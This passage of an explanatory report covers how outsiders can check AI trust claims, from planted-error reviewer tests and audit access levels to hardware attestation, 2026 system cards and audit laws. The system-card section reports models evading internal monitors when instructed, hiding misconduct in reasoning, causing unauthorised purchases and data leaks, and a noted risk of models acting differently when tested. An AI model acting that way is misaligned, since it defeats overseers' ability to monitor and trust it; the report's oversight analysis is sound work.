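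The number of planted errors determines what the agency can claim afterwards. The Wilson interval, a standard method for percentages, gives the range of true detection rates that fit the result. For an observed rate p among n planted errors, it is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence

| Planted errors | Caught | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
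| 20 | 15 | 75% | 53% to 89% |
| 60 | 45 | 75% | 63% to 84% |

Both tests give a catch rate of 75%, but only the larger one supports a claim that reviewers catch at least 60% of errors. Neither supports a claim of at least 75%, which would require reviewers to catch 52 of the 60 errors.

The correct cases matter just as much. If reviewers wrongly overturn 15 of the 290 correct cases, the interval runs from 3% to 8%. Even at the bad end of both ranges, where reviewers catch 63% of errors and wrongly overturn 8% of correct cases, review would reduce weekly errors from 80 to about 67. With only 60 correct cases and 3 overturned, the interval would reach 14%. At that rate reviewers would create about 35 errors a week, and the agency couldn't be sure that review helps.

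The planted errors have to resemble real ones. Suppose 30 of the 60 are obvious typing errors, which reviewers always catch, and 30 are two-month payslip totals, of which they catch half. The overall catch rate is again 75%, but that isn't the rate for either kind. The agency should draw the errors from its own records in roughly their natural proportions and report a separate catch rate for each common kind. It should also spread them over all its reviewers. If two people do the whole test, the interval applies only to them, and a colleague may catch far fewer errors.

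### What can distort the result

People read more carefully when they know they are being tested. AESIA's advice to keep deliberate errors out of live work makes this hard to avoid, so the agency should treat the result as an upper limit on the share of errors reviewers normally catch. It can compare the time per case in the test with the logs from a normal week. If reviewers took 12 minutes in the test and usually take 5, the result does not show how well they catch errors at their usual pace.

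A second reading of finished cases avoids the problem. An experienced official reviews a random sample of last month's deferred cases without seeing the first decisions, and the agency counts how many of the assistant's errors the first reviewer caught. Nobody has to plant errors, and applicants who were wrongly refused can get their money. The official needs to read about 350 cases to find about 60 real errors, so this method costs as much as the planted test, and she will miss a few errors herself.

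Rare errors are harder to test for. Only 4% of the 700 confident cases are wrong, so a realistic test with 60 errors would need 1,500 files. A smaller test with a higher error rate would overstate how well reviewers do, because people find a larger share of errors when errors are common. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers look for objects in simulated baggage scans. The volunteers missed 7% of the objects when half the bags contained one and 30% when only 1 bag in 100 did.

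Better AI may similarly reduce reviewers' effort. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters review nearly 8,000 applications with AI recommendations of differing quality. Those with the better AI put in less effort and judged the applications less accurately than those with the weaker one. An improved assistant also raises the break-even point. If a new version halves the errors among the 300 deferred cases to 26, reviewers who still overturn 5% of the correct ones have to catch 53% of the errors, up from 24%, to offset the errors they introduce.

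Some cases, such as certain hardship payments, have no agreed right answer. The agency can have three experienced officials judge every test case independently and score only the cases on which they agree. It then has to publish the share it left out. If it left out a fifth of the cases, the detection rate applies only to the other four fifths. For the excluded cases, the agency can check only whether reviewers considered the relevant facts and gave reasons.

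Langer and colleagues note that nobody has settled how often to repeat such tests. The agency could sensibly run the full test before launch and again after a new model version, a redesigned screen, a large change in caseload or an influx of new staff. Between full tests, it can plant 20 errors every few months to check for a drop in performance. Such a small test can't confirm that reviewers catch at least 60% of errors unless they find nearly all of the planted ones. But if they catch only 7, the interval runs from 18% to 57%, and the agency knows that its last result no longer holds.

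## Checking a trust claim from outside

Suppose the benefits agency runs the test with planted errors, its caseworkers catch 45 of the 60, and the head of the agency announces that human oversight works. An applicant's lawyer could object that the agency chose the errors, kept the files and wrote the report. The same objection applies when the vendor advertises 92% accuracy. Critics of trustworthy AI argue more generally that nobody else can find out whether a developer's claim is true, because the developer chooses the test, holds the records and reports the result. Precise wording doesn't solve this, because an outsider without the cases can't check even a clear claim such as "80 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong."

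### Verifiable claims

Brundage, Avin and colleagues, many of whom worked at AI companies, including OpenAI, gave the best-known early answer to how outsiders can check a trust claim in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020). They define a verifiable claim as a falsifiable statement whose likelihood people can assess with evidence and arguments, which is a lower standard than proof. They compare this to flying, where passengers board a plane mainly because of the technology, laws and institutions that keep air travel safe, not because of an aircraft manufacturer's advertising.

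"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" recommended ten mechanisms that would let outsiders assess developers' claims, and several now exist. Large developers routinely use red teams, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, and some pay bounties to outsiders who get around their safeguards. A public AI Incident Database has collected reports of failures since 2020. The AI Act will require logs for high-risk systems. Chip makers sell AI processors with security features, and in 2024 the US government began a pilot programme that gives academics computing power. Tools for protecting privacy during training are available. Research on interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its output, has progressed but rarely settles a dispute about a product. Detailed public accounts of the computing power behind a model are still uncommon.

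Independent auditing, the first item on Brundage and colleagues' list, exists only in part. Outsiders do test models before release, but usually at the developer's invitation. Brundage and colleagues also conceded that some important claims can't be verified, and that verification alone won't give developers a reason to behave well.

### Evidence in order of strength

The vendor claims that at most 2% of the recommendations marked "high confidence" are wrong. The evidence for this could take six forms, from weakest to strongest.

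1. **A statement.** The vendor's brochure gives the figure.
2. **A document.** The vendor publishes how it defined and counted errors, so readers can look for gaps and hold it to what it wrote.
3. **The developer's own test.** The vendor publishes the sample size, the kinds of case and the number of errors.
4. **An outsider's test with limited access.** A university sends 500 fictitious applications through the ordinary interface and counts the errors itself.
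5. **An outsider's test with deep access.** An auditor draws real cases from the agency's records and examines the model, its training data and the vendor's internal results.
6. **A result anyone can reproduce.** The model, the test cases and the scoring program are all public.

The order reflects how hard it would be for a false claim to go undetected. It doesn't account for the relevance or quality of a test. The agency can learn little about performance on payslips from a reproducible score on school exam questions, and a vendor's careful test on 5,000 cases can be more informative than an outsider's quick test on 20. Because the agency can't publish its applicants' files, the strongest evidence it can normally offer is an audit with deep access.

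An admission that hurts whoever makes it deserves extra weight. If a vendor says its assistant is weak on photographed payslips, the vendor has little reason to have made that up.

### What an outsider can check today

| Principle | What an outsider can check | Access needed | What remains on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance | Whether a signed model file is unchanged; whether a cited passage supports a statement; whether an image has a valid credential | The file, the answer with its sources, or the image | Where the training data came from; which version of a hosted model answered; whether log entries were true when written |
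| Uncertainty discipline | Whether stated confidence matches accuracy on the outsider's own questions; how often the system abstains | Ordinary queries and known right answers | Whether the match holds for the operator's real cases; whether the model saw the questions in training |
| Human control | Whether override and stop functions work; whether an agent asks before a serious action | A demonstration or a test account | How many errors reviewers catch in a normal week; how much time they have; whether anyone acts on an alarm |

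Uncertainty discipline is the easiest of the three to check from outside, because a tester needs only questions with known answers. Human control is the hardest, because the evidence is in an office rather than in the software. An applicant can check less. EU data protection law lets her ask for the data the agency holds about her, so she may be able to trace her own refusal, but she can't calculate an error rate from one case.

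Records are particularly hard to check from outside. *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries* (Li and Xia, 2026) illustrates this with a company whose AI agent renews a cloud service. The cloud provider sees a properly authenticated request but doesn't see what the employee asked for or what limits she set. The company can supply its log, which is only its own account of the matter in dispute. Li and Xia distinguish four questions: whether a record comes from its supposed author, whether anyone has altered it, whether the event happened, and whether the evidence is sufficient for the decision. As with signed models and images, a valid signature answers only the first two.

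Under one proposal, each organisation would sign statements about the part it controls. If the benefits assistant queries tax records, the tax office could keep its own signed list of queries, and an auditor could compare that list with the agency's log. The design has no prototype, and two organisations can still make the same mistake or collude. But it would address part of the problem, because the agency would no longer hold all the records about itself.

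### What questions and answers can't show

Most outside tests of commercial models are *black-box*, meaning the tester sends inputs and reads outputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this with two deeper kinds of access. With *white-box* access, an auditor can read the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), observe its internal activity and retrain it. *Outside-the-box* access covers the training data, code, documentation and the developer's internal test results.

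*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box tests are the minimum for an informative audit, because they give concrete evidence about the specific system and work with any kind of model. It also says the results are sure to match how the system would behave in practice, which is too strong a claim. In 2015 US regulators revealed that Volkswagen's diesel cars recognised emissions tests and ran cleanly only during them. An AI company could likewise recognise an auditor's account and serve it a better model, and some models behave differently when they detect a test.

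Even an honest vendor's product can have faults that queries miss. Suppose the assistant misreads payslips from one payroll program, which 1 applicant in 2,000 uses. An auditor who tests 1,000 randomly chosen applications has a 61% chance of seeing none of these payslips (0.9995^1000). The fault would still affect about 26 people a year. If she could read the list of payroll formats in the training data, she might notice within minutes that this one was missing.

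Casper and colleagues describe further limits of black-box testing. A tester can't examine parts of a system separately, so she may credit the model with good behaviour that comes from a filter the vendor could later remove. A language model's explanation of its decision often doesn't reflect how it reached that decision. The tester can show that a fault exists by finding an example, but a finite number of queries can't rule one out without further assumptions.

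Their example is *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. An auditor wants to know whether a model answers differently once a user mentions being conservative or liberal. With queries alone, she can only collect answers that look even-handed. With white-box access, she can train a simple classifier on the model's internal activity and test whether it can distinguish the two kinds of user. If it can't, she has stronger evidence that a user's politics don't affect the answers.

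Such methods are still immature, as Casper and colleagues acknowledge, and a classifier may fail simply because it is a poor classifier. Three of the paper's authors worked at Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models and would benefit from deeper access. For the benefits agency, outside-the-box access is probably more useful. An auditor who learns that 95% of the training cases concerned salaried workers knows where to look next without having to interpret the model's weights.

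### What chips and cryptographic proofs can add

*Hardware attestation* would let the agency check that the vendor's servers run the version an auditor examined. A secure processor computes a digest of the software and model it has loaded, then signs the digest with a key that the manufacturer built in. The agency compares this digest with the audited version's digest. Nvidia has offered the necessary features on its AI processors since the H100 generation.

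Hardware attestation moves trust from the vendor to the chip maker, and determined attackers can break it. In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD server processors with equipment costing less than 1,000 dollars. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which protects a bank from a stranger on the internet but not an auditor from a vendor that owns the machines and can open them at any time.

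*Zero-knowledge proofs* let a vendor prove mathematically, without relying on a chip, that a particular model produced a given output from a given input. The vendor first publishes a cryptographic commitment to the model, which fixes the weights without revealing them. The proofs are slow to generate. Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang reported in *zkLLM* (2024) that a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters took up to 15 minutes. At that speed, proving all 1,000 weekly recommendations would take one machine 250 hours, more than the 168 hours in a week. Larger models and longer answers would take more time.

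The agency could ask for proofs of a random sample instead. The vendor would commit to all its outputs on Friday, and the agency would then choose 20 to be proved, which would take 5 hours. If the vendor had secretly used a cheaper model for 10% of cases, the sample would have an 88% chance (1 − 0.9^20) of including at least one of them. The vendor must not know the selection in advance, or it could use the proper model for just those 20.

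Attestation and proofs, like signatures, identify a model but don't show that it is good, so they are most useful after an auditor has examined the model.

### Two safety documents from September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. Each company published a long safety document, known as a system card, and a short summary for people who don't read the full document.

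The two summaries give no rate of factual errors and don't compare stated confidence with accuracy, so they don't help an agency decide how far to believe a model's answers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) makes seven points, mostly about cyber capabilities, misuse, alignment and monitoring. The safety summary near the top of Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) covers the model's conduct as an agent and its resistance to *prompt injection*, malicious instructions hidden in material that the model reads.

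The table grades the evidence in the summaries, the system cards and related documents. A company whose summary is empty may still have taken measurements, and both companies refer readers to their system cards for details.

| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Data origin | Statement: varied datasets, filtered to reduce personal information | Document, but for the earlier Claude Opus 5 |
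| Factual confidence | Developer's own test of errors, with no comparison of confidence and accuracy | No figure in the launch summary |
| Human control | Developer's own tests; outside test of prompt injection, reported by OpenAI | Developer's own tests; outside tests before release, reported by Anthropic |

The data section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) names no data sources. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), a separate document, identifies the provider and the model version, Opus 5. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models on the EU market, including OpenAI, to produce a summary of this kind. A buyer should ask both companies for the summary that covers the exact version on sale. Outsiders can't verify even a complete summary, because they can't compare it with the data.

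OpenAI tested Astra on conversations in which users had reported factual errors by earlier models, and found that it made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI warns that these cases are unusually difficult, so the results don't show how often Astra makes errors in ordinary use. Outsiders can't repeat the test without the conversations. The test also counts errors without measuring how confident the model sounded. Buyers learned more about Astra's caution from the independent finance test, in which it abstained on 96% of questions. That test required only ordinary access to the model.

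**Human control.** In OpenAI's simulated workplaces, Astra caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase, in 3.4% of runs, and in 3.0% when OpenAI gave it a policy on when to ask for the user's approval. The same policy reduced the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol from 18.8% to 8.0%. With the policy, Astra's unauthorised transactions fell from 6.8% to 4.3%, but its data leaks stayed about the same (4.3% without it, 4.5% with it). Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 got the best scores of any model so far on its automated audit of thousands of simulated scenarios, and was much less likely than recent models to exceed the limits it was given or take actions that are hard to reverse. These tests measure the model's behaviour, but not whether the person asked for approval would notice a bad request.

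Outsiders did some of the testing in both cases. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, tried 1,810 prompt injections on Astra. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated success rate was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR, a research organisation, and a second evaluator, Frontier Design, tested Opus 5.5 before release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) states that external testing agreed with the company's own finding that the model is far from replacing its researchers. In both documents, though, the developer reports the outsiders' findings. Casper and colleagues argue that nobody can properly interpret an audit without knowing the auditor's access and methods. It also matters whether the auditor was free to publish a different conclusion.

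Outsiders can check some things. Anthropic released an open-source sandbox, which is software that limits what an agent can do. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) notes that security teams can audit it. OpenAI reports Astra's scores on HealthBench, a public test of medical answers that others can run. OpenAI corrected those scores on 22 September, 19 days after release, because of a mistake in its set-up. The correction is to OpenAI's credit, but it also shows that a company can report wrong figures without intending to mislead.

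Both companies also disclosed unfavourable results. OpenAI reports that Astra's written reasoning reveals less about misconduct than its predecessor's, and that the model sometimes evaded internal monitors when testers instructed it to. Anthropic reports that, in tests of agents without production safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model the company evaluated. These admissions make the documents more credible than advertising, but readers still can't know what either company left out.

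### How much developers disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford, scores developers from 0 to 100 on how much they publish about their data, computing power, models and use. The average rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to about 40 in December 2025. In the 2025 edition, IBM scored 95, Anthropic 46 and OpenAI 35, and xAI and Midjourney came last with 14 each. Meta fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18. Developers disclosed least about training data, computing power, and the use and effects of their models.

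Part of the fall may come from changes to the Index, since the 2025 edition added questions and companies. The drops at Meta and Mistral are harder to explain by those changes alone. The Index also measures whether a company discloses something, not whether it is true, so a company could score well with detailed documents and no outside test. Still, IBM's score suggests that commercial developers can publish far more than most do.

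### What happened when a city required audits

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, is the best-studied audit requirement for AI. Employers who use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor check the tools for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The audit compares how often a tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups, but the law sets no limit on the difference, so an employer can publish a bad result and keep using the tool.

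For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An outsider who finds no report therefore can't tell whether the employer uses no such tool, has decided that its tool isn't covered, or is ignoring the law.

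Official enforcement didn't resolve the uncertainty. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while state auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* (2024) and found that the law also didn't clearly define which tools it covers or who counts as an independent auditor.

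The benefits agency's contract could avoid these weaknesses by stating that the assistant is covered, setting a limit that the assistant could fail to meet, and requiring the vendor to publish a notice whether or not an audit took place. If there was no audit, the notice would have to explain why.

### Who has to be audited

The AI Act doesn't require an outside audit for most high-risk systems. For systems that are high-risk because of their use, including the benefits assistant, the provider usually checks its own compliance, signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark. Some biometric systems need an assessment by an outside body, mainly where the provider hasn't fully applied harmonised standards. AI in products such as medical devices follows the procedure for that product, which often includes an outside assessment. The legislators said they relied on self-assessment because professional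 certifiers still had little experience with AI. Authorities will be able to demand documents and data, and in limited cases source code. But when these duties start to apply in December 2027, the CE mark on a benefits assistant will normally mean that the vendor assessed its own compliance.

President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. A company's promise to appoint an auditor is only a statement, though appointing one under the accord may well produce useful evidence.

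California's Assembly Bill 1405, as passed by the Assembly in 2025, would make AI auditors join a public register before carrying out audits required by state law, and would let people report misconduct by those auditors. It would not oblige anyone to hire an auditor. Illinois's Senate Bill 315 deals with audits of AI developers. Buyers should check when a measure's duties begin, because a bill, or a law not yet in force, provides no evidence about a product on sale today. An audit of a model's developer also can't show whether caseworkers in a particular benefits office have time to read the files.

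### Who pays the auditor

An auditor who depends on the vendor for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013) reports an experiment by Esther Duflo and colleagues with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India, where plants normally chose and paid their own auditors. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants they audited reduced their pollution.

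AI audits may differ, since measuring smoke is simpler than judging oversight, but the arrangement is easy to copy. The vendor could pay into a fund, and the agency's inspectorate could choose the auditor, fix the fee and have a second auditor repeat part of the work. The contract should let the auditor publish without the vendor's consent, except for agreed secrets. Brundage and colleagues suggest licensing auditors, though they doubt whether one licence could cover such a varied field.

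### What counts as passing

Independent auditors also need criteria. A financial auditor compares accounts with rules that the company didn't write. In January 2024, Casper and colleagues found no widely adopted norms for AI audits, and there is still no single accepted set. Two auditors could examine the same assistant and reach opposite verdicts because only one of them tested photographed payslips. In January 2026, Miles Brundage's new institute, AVERI, proposed four levels of assurance for audits of leading developers. Readers could at least see from the level how deeply an auditor had looked.

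*Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* (Lupo, Vo and Locke, 2026) compares thirteen audit frameworks and argues that they rely too much on documents and occasional reviews. An audit done in January may no longer apply in February if the vendor has rewritten the assistant's instructions. The paper proposes testing controls continuously and combining the results into a current rating, as security teams already do for computer networks.

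The point about timing is sound, especially for agents that change often. But if the ratings come from the operator's own monitoring tools, the operator is still testing itself, just more often. The paper has a similar problem, because Lupo and colleagues designed the benchmark on which they found existing frameworks inadequate and then rated their own framework "posture-ready". The benefits agency could combine continuous monitoring by the vendor with unannounced checks by an auditor, who would also check whether the monitoring had missed anything.

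### The case for limiting access

Developers have good reasons not to disclose everything. Someone who steals a model's weights gets the product of an enormous investment and can remove the model's safeguards. OpenAI classifies Astra as able to find and exploit unknown security flaws without step-by-step human guidance, so a leak of its weights could harm people who have never used the model. Training methods are trade secrets. Training data, users' conversations and benefit applications contain personal information.

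Casper and colleagues reply that auditors can have deep access without taking a copy of the model. Auditors could send programs to the developer's servers, which would run them on the model and return only the results. They could first develop these programs on a mock model. For more flexible work, they could use a secure room at the company. Other fields manage comparable risks. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, has more than 300 inspectors for nuclear sites. Auditors can sign confidentiality agreements, as employees do, and employees may be the greater risk because AI companies regularly recruit from one another.

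Remote access doesn't fully solve the problem, because some apparently harmless results can help an outsider reconstruct the weights, so somebody has to settle disputes about particular requests. Developers' concerns therefore justify controls on access to the weights of powerful models. But they are a much weaker reason to withhold the number of cases in a test, the kinds of data a model learned from or the terms of an auditor's contract, none of which would help a thief much.

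An audit of the benefits agency requires little of the most sensitive material. The auditor can measure calibration from past recommendations and their correct outcomes, and can measure the caseworkers' detection rate without seeing the model. She needs real applications, which the agency can show her under a duty of confidentiality but can't publish. Applicants will have to rely on her report, so they should be able to read who chose her, who paid her and what she was allowed to see.
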